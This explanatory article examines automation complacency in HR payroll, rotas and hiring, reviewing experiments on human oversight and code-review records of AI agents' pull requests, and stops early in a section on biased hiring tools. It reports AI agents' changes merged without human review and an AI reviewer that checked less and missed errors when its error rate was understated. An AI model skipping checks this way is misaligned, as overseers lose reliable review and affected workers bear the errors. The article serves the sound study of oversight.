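# Automation complacency in routine HR administration: why organisations stop reviewing automated payroll, scheduling and personnel decisions

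## What automation complacency means in payroll, scheduling and personnel work

Automation complacency means checking an automated process less than its real error rate and the seriousness of its errors warrant, usually after a run of correct results. Much of the early research on it concerned aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, where pilots and operators monitor equipment that rarely fails. Human resources (HR) departments now have a similar arrangement. Employers use software to calculate pay, build rotas (work schedules), deduct breaks, process leave and recommend whom to hire or dismiss, and they assign a reviewer to check the results before or after they take effect.

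Most of this work is routine and most of the results are right. But an error can make someone lose a week's rent or a job, and software that gets one case wrong will often get every similar case wrong.

### The path of a payslip

In an invented example, a hospital porter earns £14 an hour. The contract gives time and a half for hours beyond 150 in a month, and a 25 per cent premium for hours at night. HR staff entered those terms in the personnel system when the porter started. In March the porter works 156 hours, 40 of them at night, and fills in an electronic timesheet. The supervisor who confirms the hours has to check them properly, because nobody later in the process will know whether the porter was there.

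The pay software then applies its rules to calculate the porter's gross pay. It adds £2,100 for 150 hours at £14, £126 for six overtime hours at £21 and £140 for 40 night hours at an extra £3.50, for a total of £2,366. The software does the same for every other employee. One complete calculation and payment of wages for a pay period is called a payroll run.

Nobody reads several thousand payslips a month, so the software produces an exception report, a list of items that its rules mark as unusual for a person to check. These might include missing bank details, or gross pay that differs from last month's by more than 10 per cent. A payroll officer works through the list, a manager approves the run, and the bank pays the employees.

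Suppose that a new pay agreement raised the night premium to 30 per cent from 1 March, and nobody updated the table in the software. The porter should have received £168 for the night hours but got £140. The missing £28 is a little over 1 per cent of gross pay, far too small for the exception report. The April check misses it too, because the software compares the payslip with March's, which was also wrong. The supervisor confirmed the right hours, the payroll officer cleared every item on the list, and the manager approved a run with no open exceptions. Everyone in the chain did the job as described, but if 400 people work the same nights, the hospital underpays them by £11,200 a month. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already described this gap in industrial plants. People cannot watch for rare faults all day, so alarms must do it, and then somebody has to notice when the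 alarms fail.

Rotas follow a similar process. Software proposes a schedule based on expected demand for each shift, contracts, skills, rest rules and staff's stated availability. A manager looks at it before publishing, and may be the only person who knows that both people on Saturday night are new starters. For leave requests, the employee enters dates and a type of leave, the software checks them against the remaining balance and eligibility rules, and a manager or HR officer approves or refuses the request. The decision then updates the records used for both pay and scheduling. If a medical absence is recorded under the wrong type, the mistake may appear weeks later as missing pay or a mark for poor attendance, when the person looking at it has never seen the doctor's note.

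An override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject the system's output. A review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to make that decision. A nominal review, or rubber-stamping, is recorded as done but could not have changed the result. The manager's approval of the March run was nominal for the night premium, because the manager saw totals and exceptions, neither of which could have revealed the old rate.

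### Rules, predictions and agents

The way software reaches its result determines what a reviewer can usefully check. Fixed-rule software does most payroll calculation. People write its rules in advance, and the same inputs always give the same output, so anyone with a calculator and the pay agreement can recalculate the porter's pay.

Programs that rank job applicants or forecast staffing needs estimate from patterns in past data, so a reviewer cannot check the result by redoing a calculation. One bad ranking proves little, because even a good program will misjudge some applicants. The reviewer needs separate evidence about the applicant to check a ranking, and the employer needs figures from many cases to see whether the program's errors tend in one direction.

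The AI agents that HR vendors sold in 2025 and 2026 also act on what they produce. An agent built on a language model can read an employee's message, look up the leave policy, change a record and send the reply. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software commentator's essay on office work, describes the usual set-up, in which agents do the work and a human operator monitors them and steps in if something goes wrong. Someone reviewing an agent's work needs to see the steps as well as the outcome. Bainbridge wrote that an operator can check a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer makes them by methods, and at a rate, that the operator can follow. An agent that settles two hundred leave queries in a morning works too fast for that.

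The tasks are often simple. TechTarget, a trade publication, lists answering questions about leave, entering data and routing requests among HR's uses for AI, and advises a human check wherever a task needs context or judgement. It also reports that, according to Julia Lamm of the consultancy PwC, chatbots had not reduced the work of clients' HR staff, because employees still went to HR to confirm the answers. These employees were not complacent, but they had their own leave at stake, unlike someone reviewing other people's leave.

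It is hard to establish how much HR work is automated. The most specific figures come from a survey by ADP, which sells payroll services. DeSilva (2026), an executive vice president at ADP, cites the survey in *ADP: what 77 years of payroll taught us about AI*. Of the organisations surveyed, 52 per cent had automated data collection, 49 per cent data entry, 47 per cent reconciliations and 49 per cent reporting. "Automated" here covers much more than AI. DeSilva also warns, correctly, that a company that automates a flawed process scales its errors, though ADP sells the human expertise that DeSilva recommends as the remedy.

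Figures from outside the HR trade cover government work in general. The Roosevelt Institute (2025), a US think tank, compared two surveys. In October 2023, mayors reported that only 2 per cent of cities were using AI. In September 2024, more than half of senior government workers surveyed by the consultancy Ernst & Young were regularly using AI applications. The institute attributes the difference partly to fast growth and partly to workers using AI without an official decision to adopt it. Neither figure measures how many payroll runs or leave decisions go through AI, so neither should be used to estimate it.

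### Complacency and bias

Suppose the payroll officer at the hospital used to recalculate ten payslips by hand after every pay agreement, but stopped after all ten came out right for three years. Payroll then goes out with the old night premium. The software raises no flag, and nobody checks. This is automation complacency because the officer checked less than the risk called for. The missed error alone does not prove complacency, since an officer who checked a sensible sample could also have missed it through bad luck.

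Automation bias is following a system's recommendation even though other available information shows it is wrong. For example, an absence-tracking program might recommend a warning letter for an employee who missed four shifts. The manager opens the employee's file, which contains an approved leave form for those dates, but sends the letter anyway. Checking files more often would not have prevented this mistake, because the manager saw the form and gave the recommendation more weight.

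Over-reliance, which means depending on a system more than its performance justifies, covers both complacency and automation bias. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called it misuse and said it could lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. In an experiment reported in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separated the two by varying how the system first failed after a long run of correct advice. It gave either wrong advice, to bring out bias, or no advice, to bring out complacency.

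Other writers distinguish less sharply between complacency and bias. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, an article on decisions by public bodies, describes automation bias as excessive or inappropriate trust in computers, through which decision-makers partly give up their own judgement. Both the hospital's payroll officer and the manager with the leave form would fit that description. The narrower meanings are more useful to an employer because the remedies differ. Countering complacency requires someone to look at cases the software did not flag, while countering bias requires the reviewer to weigh the file on its own merits.

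Approval records cannot show whether reviewers do either. An employer needs to know their detection rate, which is the share of real errors in the checked items that they catch. Calculating it requires knowing where the errors are. One way is to place known errors, called seeded errors, among real cases, measure whether reviewers catch them, and remove them before they have any effect. Bainbridge advised against a cruder version, artificially increasing the computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting the system.

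### What the monitoring experiments found

The first experiment to measure how complacency affects performance used a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. In some conditions the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. In others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

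After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the changing one. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So the problem came from combining steady automation with other work.

Conditions are similar in a payroll office in the last two days before payday, when there are new starters to enter and the telephone is ringing. But the numbers do not apply to payroll, and the 20 minutes have no obvious equivalent there. Participants watched a simulated aircraft in real time, whereas a payroll officer reads a list once a month and can go back over it.

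Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The operator attends to the work that will not get done otherwise and gives the automated task whatever attention is left. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. This research offers little support for an employer that responds to an error with a reminder to "check carefully" or a second signature.

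Not every experiment has shown the expected loss. In 1989 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, published a study of simulated air traffic control in which a computer aid pointed out possible conflicts between aircraft and occasionally failed. The researchers expected people with the aid to be less alert and to detect conflicts less efficiently than people without it, but the results did not support this. Monitoring appears to have been the participants' only task. If so, the finding agrees with the 1993 result that people performed well when they had a single task.

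Even undivided attention has limits. Bainbridge, drawing on Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a source where very little happens. The sessions in the 1993 experiment lasted about that long. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe (2025) argues from existing theories and findings that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for human beings.

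A more awkward objection is to the word "complacency" itself. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor system design may be at fault. *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on aviation safety that quotes them, raises the possibility that the term had become a convenient label for British rail investigators, who had listed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75 per cent of the track-worker accidents and incidents they examined dating back to 2005. A reviewer with six tasks to finish in an afternoon is dividing attention sensibly by seldom checking a system that is nearly always right, even though some errors will get through and look like neglect only in hindsight.

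Bainbridge's paper gives another reason for the objection. If an employer bought the software because staff could not apply hundreds of pay rules reliably, it cannot expect the same staff to verify those rules at a glance. She called the human monitor's task in such cases impossible. Parasuraman and Riley used the term "automation abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it.

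The objection is a good one against anybody who infers complacency from a missed error. It does less damage to a definition that ties the right amount of checking to error rates and costs. Roughly, a check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the item is wrong, d the detection rate, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. Say a check takes five minutes and costs £2, and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors. If one timesheet in a hundred leaves out two hours, worth £28 to the porter, then checking a timesheet a second time is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × £28, or about 22 pence. The hospital would be right not to bother. But if there is one chance in twenty that the premium table is wrong after a pay agreement, and the mistake would run for a year across 400 people, the loss is £134,400. Recalculating a single night worker's payslip is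 then worth £5,376.

The same hospital can therefore be complacent about tables even if its approach to timesheets is sensible. An employer that counts only its own costs will also check too little and think it is being efficient, because it pays for the checks while the night staff bear most of the underpayment.

### How an organisation might stop reviewing

These experiments tested individuals at screens for minutes or hours, whereas an employer stops reviewing automated decisions over years, as budgets and job descriptions change and staff resign. The sequence below is one way this could happen, and is a hypothesis to be tested against real payroll failures and personnel cases.

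1. Checks find little. The recalculated payslips come out right month after month. Bainbridge held that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period.

2. Managers cut review time. An hour that finds nothing looks like an hour to save, and sometimes it is. Each reviewer gets more cases, or somebody raises the thresholds on the exception report so that the list gets shorter.

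3. The people who knew the rules leave. Knowledge that people rarely use becomes hard to recall, Bainbridge wrote, and they acquire it only through use and feedback. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were living off the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A payroll officer who once worked out night premiums by hand may notice that £140 looks low, and a successor who has only ever cleared exceptions probably will not. Canada's government removed such people when it brought in its Phoenix payroll system.

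4. Errors no longer reach anyone who can see a pattern. Underpaid porters complain one at a time, through a web form or a call centre, and a clerk corrects each payslip. Forty corrections of £28 on one desk would send an expert straight to the premium table. Spread over five clerks and three months, they are forty small queries.

5. Managers take the recorded approval as proof of accuracy. Every payroll run has its signature, so an auditor finds the file complete. Bainbridge observed that employers make operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, and that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Whether such an approval counts in law as human review is a separate question.

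An employer that has reached the fourth step sees fewer of its own errors, which gives it a fresh reason to cut the checks.

People can come to accept a risk without ever deciding to be careless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan made this point about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA's managers and engineers had come to accept damage to the seals in the booster rockets because earlier flights had returned safely despite it. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Aerossurance describes an everyday example from the railway near Doncaster in 2015. A track team walked back from a job without having the trains stopped and came to no harm, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch, and had a near miss. In payroll, the equivalent is approving a run without opening the exception report and then getting no complaints on payday. A payday without complaints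 is weaker evidence than a safe landing, because an underpaid porter may not know what the night premium should be.

Bainbridge was writing about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Ida Lindgren, an information systems researcher at Linköping University in Sweden, applied the argument to public administration in *Ironies of Public Service Automation* (2023) and in a 2024 article in *Government Information Quarterly*. Swedish municipalities have been automating the handling of applications and other cases, and *Från blankett till robot* ("From form to robot"; Lindgren, Toll and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the work is demanding, requires many kinds of competence and is more complex than people assume. This matters for the third step, because an employer that underestimates how much its staff know will not see what it loses when they leave. A payroll team has days to correct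 a mistake, while a plant operator may have only minutes. But trouble in a plant usually becomes obvious sooner or later, and an underpayment can go unnoticed for years.

In almost every case, complacency competes with a simpler explanation. The employer may have misread the rules when it set up the software, and alert reviewers who shared the misreading would have approved every run. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the reviewers once caught errors of this kind and, if so, what changed before they stopped.

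## How checking fades: an experiment with recruiters and seven months of review records

Approval records cannot show whether reviewers catch errors, but an experimenter can find out by giving reviewers cases with known answers. Dell'Acqua did this with professional recruiters in a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He reported that they judged candidates better with a mediocre AI tool than with a good one, because the good one led them to stop paying attention. The paper's tables support only part of this now well-known finding.

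### An hour with 44 applications

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelance platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour. All had at least a year's experience in HR. Each spent about an hour on 44 applications for a software engineering job, choosing whom to interview based only on the applicants' mathematical ability.

Dell'Acqua built the applications from the OECD's international survey of adult skills, which includes a numeracy test. The recruiters never saw the scores, but he could check every decision against them. The recruiters saw a candidate's name on screen and had to click buttons to see education and other details. The website measured their effort by counting clicks and timing each decision.

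Dell'Acqua assigned the recruiters at random to four groups of 45 or 46. One group had no AI. The others saw a recommendation with each application, from a tool that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or always. The two imperfect tools were real programs that software engineers had written for an earlier study of the same data. The instructions gave the approximate accuracy of each recruiter's tool. Recruiters began with four applications without AI and eight with it, and learned after each one whether they had decided correctly. Only the remaining 32 applications counted. Recruiters got no feedback on those, and earned a larger bonus, up to $20, for greater accuracy. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions to analyse.

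Each accuracy and effort figure in the table below is the average for recruiters without AI plus the group's estimated difference from that average. The score combines the recruiter's decision with their confidence in it, so it penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones.

| Group | Followed the tool | Correct decisions | Score (1–10) | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
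| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Tool about 75% right | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| Tool about 85% right | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Perfect tool | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

The recruiters with the weaker tool decided correctly one percentage point more often than those with the stronger one, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). The evidence for the 0.21-point gap on the ten-point score is better but still borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after Dell'Acqua also adjusted for experience and initial accuracy). The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger, while the difference in clicks could easily be due to chance.

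The timings do not fit the paper's title very well. Compared with recruiters who had no tool, those with the 85 per cent tool spent almost as long on each application, and those with the 75 per cent tool spent ten seconds longer. The evidence that a mediocre tool makes people look harder is therefore stronger than the evidence that a good tool makes them look less.

Dell'Acqua also compared the first 16 scored applications with the last 16 and found that each tool's effect on accuracy changed little over the hour. The extra time recruiters spent with the weaker tool fell from 12.5 seconds to 7.8, but this drop was well within the margin of error. An hour may be too short for checking to fade.

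Recruiters who described themselves as having considerable HR experience gained 3.1 points of accuracy from the weaker tool, while the rest gained 0.4. With the perfect tool, the experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points and the rest gained 16.8. Dell'Acqua suggests that experienced people are more willing to depart from a recommendation, which helps when the tool is often wrong and hurts when it is always right. These are comparisons between subgroups, so they are less certain than the main results.

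### Why a sensible reviewer might check less

Dell'Acqua's theory does not require anyone to be lazy. In his model, a candidate is either good or not. The tool produces a signal s between 0 and 1, with high values suggesting a good candidate. The number a sets the tool's precision. Signals for good candidates follow the density a·s^(a−1), and signals for the others follow its mirror image, a·(1−s)^(a−1). At a = 1 the signal is pure noise, and as a increases, the signal approaches certainty.

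The reviewer combines the signal with p, which here means the share of all candidates who are good. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that this candidate is good, known as the posterior:

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

Next the reviewer either accepts the tool's answer or examines the case, which takes effort C. In the model, examining a case always leads to a correct decision, which is worth 1, so examining it is worth 1 − C after subtracting the effort. Accepting the tool's answer is worth P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. The reviewer therefore examines the case only when P lies between C and 1 − C, where the tool leaves enough doubt to justify the effort.

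Suppose half the candidates are good and effort costs a tenth of the value of a correct decision, so p = 1/2 and C = 0.1.

| Precision a | Tool alone is right | Cases the reviewer examines | Errors that get through | Reviewer's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 80% | 1.0% | 0.090 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% | 0.056 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 20% | 1.1% | 0.031 |

At a = 2 the posterior equals the signal, so the reviewer examines every case with a signal between 0.1 and 0.9, which is 80 per cent of cases. The tool is wrong in an average of 5 per cent of the rest, so the errors that get through make up 1.0 per cent of all cases. At a = 3 the reviewer examines only cases with a signal between 0.25 and 0.75. The average error rate among unexamined recommendations falls to 2.6 per cent, but there are three times as many of them, so the errors that get through rise to 1.6 per cent of all cases.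 At a = 4 the tool is accurate enough that this share falls again, to about 1.1 per cent.

This reviewer acts rationally throughout. The last column of the table adds the loss from effort to the loss from errors, and the total falls at every step. When the tool improves from a = 2 to a = 3, the reviewer accepts slightly more errors in return for doing half as much work.

That trade can be bad overall if people other than the reviewer bear most of the harm from errors. Suppose a wrong decision harms the candidate and the employer together ten times as much as it harms the reviewer. The total loss then rises from 0.18 to about 0.20 between a = 2 and a = 3, so the better tool makes the overall result worse. A payroll officer is in much the same position, since the officer saves the five minutes while the porter loses the night premium.

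The model's weak point for hiring is its assumption that effort always gives the right answer, since recruiters working without AI were right only 72 per cent of the time. If examining a case gives a 72 per cent chance of being right and the other numbers stay the same, a reviewer should examine only the cases where the tool's accuracy is close to chance. Joint errors then fall from about 21 per cent at a = 2 to about 11 per cent at a = 3, so the better tool helps. Dell'Acqua notes that imperfect effort changes the shape of his result, but keeps the simple version to show the tension clearly.

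The assumption suits payroll better than recruitment. Anyone who recalculates a payslip from the pay agreement will nearly always get it right, and an exception report gives a rough indication of which payslips may be wrong. As the report improves, a sensible officer will check fewer of the files it doesn't flag, so errors in those files are more likely to go unnoticed.

### Collins's objection

Jason Collins, who writes on behavioural science, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same tables. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), he pointed out that all three groups without the perfect tool made roughly the same share of correct decisions, between 72 and 75 per cent. One of those groups had a tool that was right 85 per cent of the time, and its members would have done ten points better by accepting every recommendation. Collins takes this as an argument for removing recruiters from simple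 prediction tasks and worrying less about keeping them attentive.

The table on following the tool roughly explains the ten-point loss, if "following" means making the same choice as the tool. The perfect group's results fit that reading, because it followed 85 per cent of recommendations and got 85 per cent of decisions right. On the same reading, for every 100 applications, recruiters using the 85 per cent tool would have corrected about 8 of its 15 mistakes and overturned about 18 of its 85 correct answers. They caught a little over half of the tool's mistakes, but raised more than twice as many false alarms as they made corrections.

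By the same arithmetic, recruiters with the weaker tool would have corrected about 24 of its 25 mistakes and overturned 23 of its 75 correct answers. It seems implausible that people who get 28 in 100 wrong on their own could catch nearly every mistake of a tool that, according to their instructions, erred on close calls. The paper may use a different measure of "following" for this group. Until somebody resolves this, the figures for the weaker tool are a poor basis for claims about vigilance.

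Collins also doubted that the recruiters were responding to the tools' stated accuracy. The stronger tool was described as having performed "very well", with "a few" mistakes and 85 per cent accuracy, and the weaker one as having performed "well", with "some" mistakes and 75 per cent accuracy. Collins suspected that some of the words had an effect and the numbers had none. If so, an employer could keep the better tool and describe it less warmly. He expected the difference in recruiters' accuracy to disappear in a replication, because the treatment was weak and the p-value was only just at the usual threshold, but he was more hopeful about the difference in time.

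Popular accounts of the experiment leave out these doubts. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage that Collins quotes, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none at all. The second comparison is wrong, since recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with none. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a recap for executives from the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, presents the results as "clear and striking".

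Collins's remedy goes too far for most personnel decisions, though it fits the task he was discussing. The recruiters had to guess a test score from a few facts, the tool was trained on similar data, and nothing else about the candidate mattered. A manager approving a rota may know things about the staff that are not in the software's data. Still, Collins's arithmetic shows that a human check can make results worse, and an employer cannot rule this out just because the reviewers are professionals.

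### What later experiments found

Collins asked for a replication that mixed the different wordings, but nobody appears to have run one. The nearest test used a different task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked people recruited online to judge whether statements were true or false. Depending on the condition, participants saw either an AI model's estimate of the probability that the statement was true or only the share of all statements that were true. Participants could look things up, and the experimenters recorded their time, their clicks on a search link and their reported use of outside sources.

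Seeing the AI's estimate reduced all three measures of effort by roughly a tenth. The reduction was largest where the estimate was more certain, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts. Participants spent about seven seconds less on statements that the AI rated very likely true, and one second less where its estimate was uncertain. But the loss of effort was too small to cancel the benefit of the advice. Participants were right 72.3 per cent of the time with the AI's estimate and 68.9 per cent without it.

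Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with Dell'Acqua's experiment, where they say more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40 per cent. That figure compares recruiters using the stronger tool with those using the weaker one, who were unusually slow. The stronger tool cut recruiters' time by about 7 per cent compared with working without AI, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. The equivalent cut in the fact-checking experiment was about 8 per cent, so the two studies hardly disagree on this comparison.

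The fact-checkers also repeated the recruiters' other habit. The AI model alone would have been right 73.3 per cent of the time, one percentage point more often than people who could see its answers. Agarwal and colleagues attributed this gap mainly to overconfidence, with participants giving their own information too much weight and the AI's estimate nearly the right amount. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model that was right on 86.4 per cent of the statements, even the best division of work between people and AI would barely beat the model alone.

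Some people reject good advice even when they know how good it is. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment on people's concern for their image, in which the treatment reduced how often participants followed AI recommendations by 4.5 percentage points. Participants knew the recommendations were 85 per cent accurate, but the answers they gave instead were right only about a quarter of the time.

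Reviewers do better when they can look up the answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking default judgments, which courts can issue when the person being sued does not respond. Reviewers check each case against a set of requirements, which is more like checking a leave request than choosing a software engineer. People working without the tool did worse than the tool alone on every requirement. People using it accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by over-relying on it. On most requirements, they also did better than the tool alone.

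None of these studies shows that a run of correct results makes people stop checking. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how well they caught errors in the next seven. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference either.

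Seeing three correct answers in a few minutes is very different from seeing three years of correct payslips, so the result does not rule out complacency over longer periods. It does suggest that a good first impression is not enough to cause it. Participants' attitudes to AI a week earlier did predict performance, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts.

Beck and colleagues' findings on types of error are more useful for payroll. Participants corrected 82 per cent of planted errors that were mistyped or invented figures, and about 77 per cent of those that were figures copied from the wrong row or year. They corrected 31 per cent of the errors that required understanding the rules on what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules were on every screen. An out-of-date night premium is an error of this last kind, so a payroll officer who reliably notices transposed digits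 may still miss it without having become any less careful.

### Seven months of code reviews

Experiments last about an hour, so to see whether review fades over months, researchers need records of the same people repeatedly checking the same kind of automated work. Open-source software projects publish such records. When an AI coding agent proposes a change to a program, it opens a pull request, a page where others can inspect the change before it is added. A human reviewer may approve the change, ask for revisions or just comment, and the site logs each step with a name and a time.

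In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used these logs to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months of 2025. The researchers ordered the reviews by each person's experience and divided them into ten equal bands, or deciles.

| | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
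| Reviews ending in approval | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews asking for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, a smaller change than between the extremes. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, 28 per cent became less so, and the rest did not change. Even in the last decile, most reviews ended without an approval, so "rubber-stamping" would be the wrong term.

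Pull requests did not get shorter, so their length does not explain the rise in approval of AI agents' code. Experience predicted approval for individual reviewers and the calendar date hardly did, which counts against a general change of mood over the year. The best evidence that the change was specific to AI is a comparison with human code in the same projects, although it covers a pool of reviewers and does not track individuals. Approval of code written by humans fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, while approval of agents' code rose from 30.7 per cent in January to 41.7 per cent in July.

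The typical time between the opening of a pull request and its review moved the other way, rising from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had longer backlogs and that the extra hours were mostly waiting, but the logs do not record how long anybody spent reading.

Yu, Liu and Zhang reanalysed the same reviews in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (September 2026), so their study is not an independent replication. They confirmed the rise in approvals and called it small. They had also expected comments to become vaguer and more formulaic as reviewers lost interest, but four measures of language showed no such decline. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first decile and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but these were as long and as specific as before. Reviewers commenting without much thought would more likely have written shorter, vaguer ones.

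These records cover only reviews that took place, and many agents' changes never got one. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a count by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4 per cent of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. More recent figures in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) suggest that this gap was closing. The share of agents' changes that projects accepted without review fell from over 50 per cent to about 12 per cent by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human code. Projects that skipped reviews did so far more often for changes to tests than for bug fixes, which looks like a judgement about risk. In this case review spread as automated work became more common, so it does not have to fade.

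*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers and also found little trust in AI. Sixty-five per cent said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones, and 11 per cent said they trusted them more. The gap was only slightly smaller among those who had reviewed more AI-written code. The survey gives little support to the idea that reviewers come to trust AI through exposure to it, though reviewers who distrust AI-written changes could still approve more of them each month.

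### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues concluded in their first study that habituation explained the pattern better than justified trust. They reasoned that reviewers who had rightly come to trust the agents would approve more of the code but keep inspecting it as closely as before. Instead, comments had fallen most among the reviewers whose approvals had risen most.

That argument is weak. Reviewers usually comment when they find a fault or have a doubt, so the number of comments depends on how many faults there are as well as on how hard they look. If the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers checked just as carefully. Developers updated the agents during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent and how to word the request. In that case, the changes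 would follow reviewers' experience rather than the calendar, which is the pattern in the data.

Inspecting less can also be the right response to a better tool. Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets out a model in which checking can miss errors, which it cannot do in Dell'Acqua's. The longer a reviewer searches, the likelier they are to find a mistake, but each extra minute adds less. In the paper's example, finding an existing mistake takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, while a missed mistake takes up 600 minutes later. With those numbers, checking saves time overall only if more than about 0.85 per cent of the drafts are wrong.

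Above that level, a reviewer who knows the true error rate checks just enough to let mistakes through in 0.85 per cent of drafts, however accurate the tool is. If the tool's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, the best checking time falls from about 12 minutes to 9, and mistakes still get through in 0.85 per cent of drafts. The employer gets faster work but no improvement in quality. As the tool improves, Dell'Acqua's reviewer lets through more errors for a while and Lijo's lets through the same number, but both reduce their effort and are right to do so by their own reckoning.

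If a reviewer believes that the tool is ten times more reliable than it is, and the tool is wrong more than about 8.5 per cent of the time, the misplaced trust saves the reviewer about 12 minutes a task but lets through ten times as many mistakes. After the time spent dealing with those mistakes, the net loss is about 33 minutes a task. Lijo tested the general idea on an AI model acting as reviewer. When he understated the error rate tenfold, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5 per cent of briefs, where it had previously missed none. This is not direct evidence about people, but employers that use one AI system to check another have the same problem.

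Well-informed and over-trusting reviewers look the same in an approval log, because both approve more, faster and with fewer remarks. They differ in how many errors they let through, which the code-review studies could not observe. The records therefore do not show whether the reviewers had become complacent.

Most of these reviewers may not have known enough to justify relaxing much. The median reviewer had done 17 reviews. Someone who had checked 17 changes thoroughly and found no faults could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one change in six was bad. People also learn about a tool from colleagues and from using it, so their own reviews are not their only evidence. But a reviewer who relaxes after a few good weeks is relying on very little evidence, and checking less thoroughly makes them slower to discover if they were wrong to relax.

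These review records all come from software work. Code reviewers are specialists who can see what has changed and run automatic tests, and in open-source projects many of them are free to ignore a request. A payroll manager approves thousands of payments at a time and has to meet a fixed payday. The rise in approvals is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how quickly payroll checking declines, or whether it declines at all.

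The method would transfer to payroll more easily than the numbers. A payroll system that logs who approved each run, when they opened the exception report and what they changed already holds most of the kinds of data Yu and colleagues used. Payroll corrections could also supply the missing measure, because many wrong payments are eventually corrected and can be traced to the run that caused them. If overrides and later corrections both fall, the software has probably improved, but if overrides fall while corrections for the same period keep arriving, the reviewers have relaxed too far. This comparison misses underpayments that nobody notices and so never get corrected, which an employer can find only by recalculating pay from the original rules.

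## When the recommendation is biased: three studies of human oversight in hiring

Dell'Acqua's recruiters used tools that made mistakes at a stated rate. A hiring tool can also favour one group of applicants over another, and a reviewer who sees only a few cases may never see a recommendation that looks wrong. Employers and lawmakers often rely on human reviewers to correct this bias. People in an American experiment reproduced the bias almost exactly, and those in a European experiment ignored most of the advice but still discriminated. Recruiters at a Danish company made the software's lists more balanced.

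### Choosing between equal candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, recruited 528 people in the United States through an online research panel. For each of four vacancies, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic depending on the participant's group, and the fifth was plainly unqualified.

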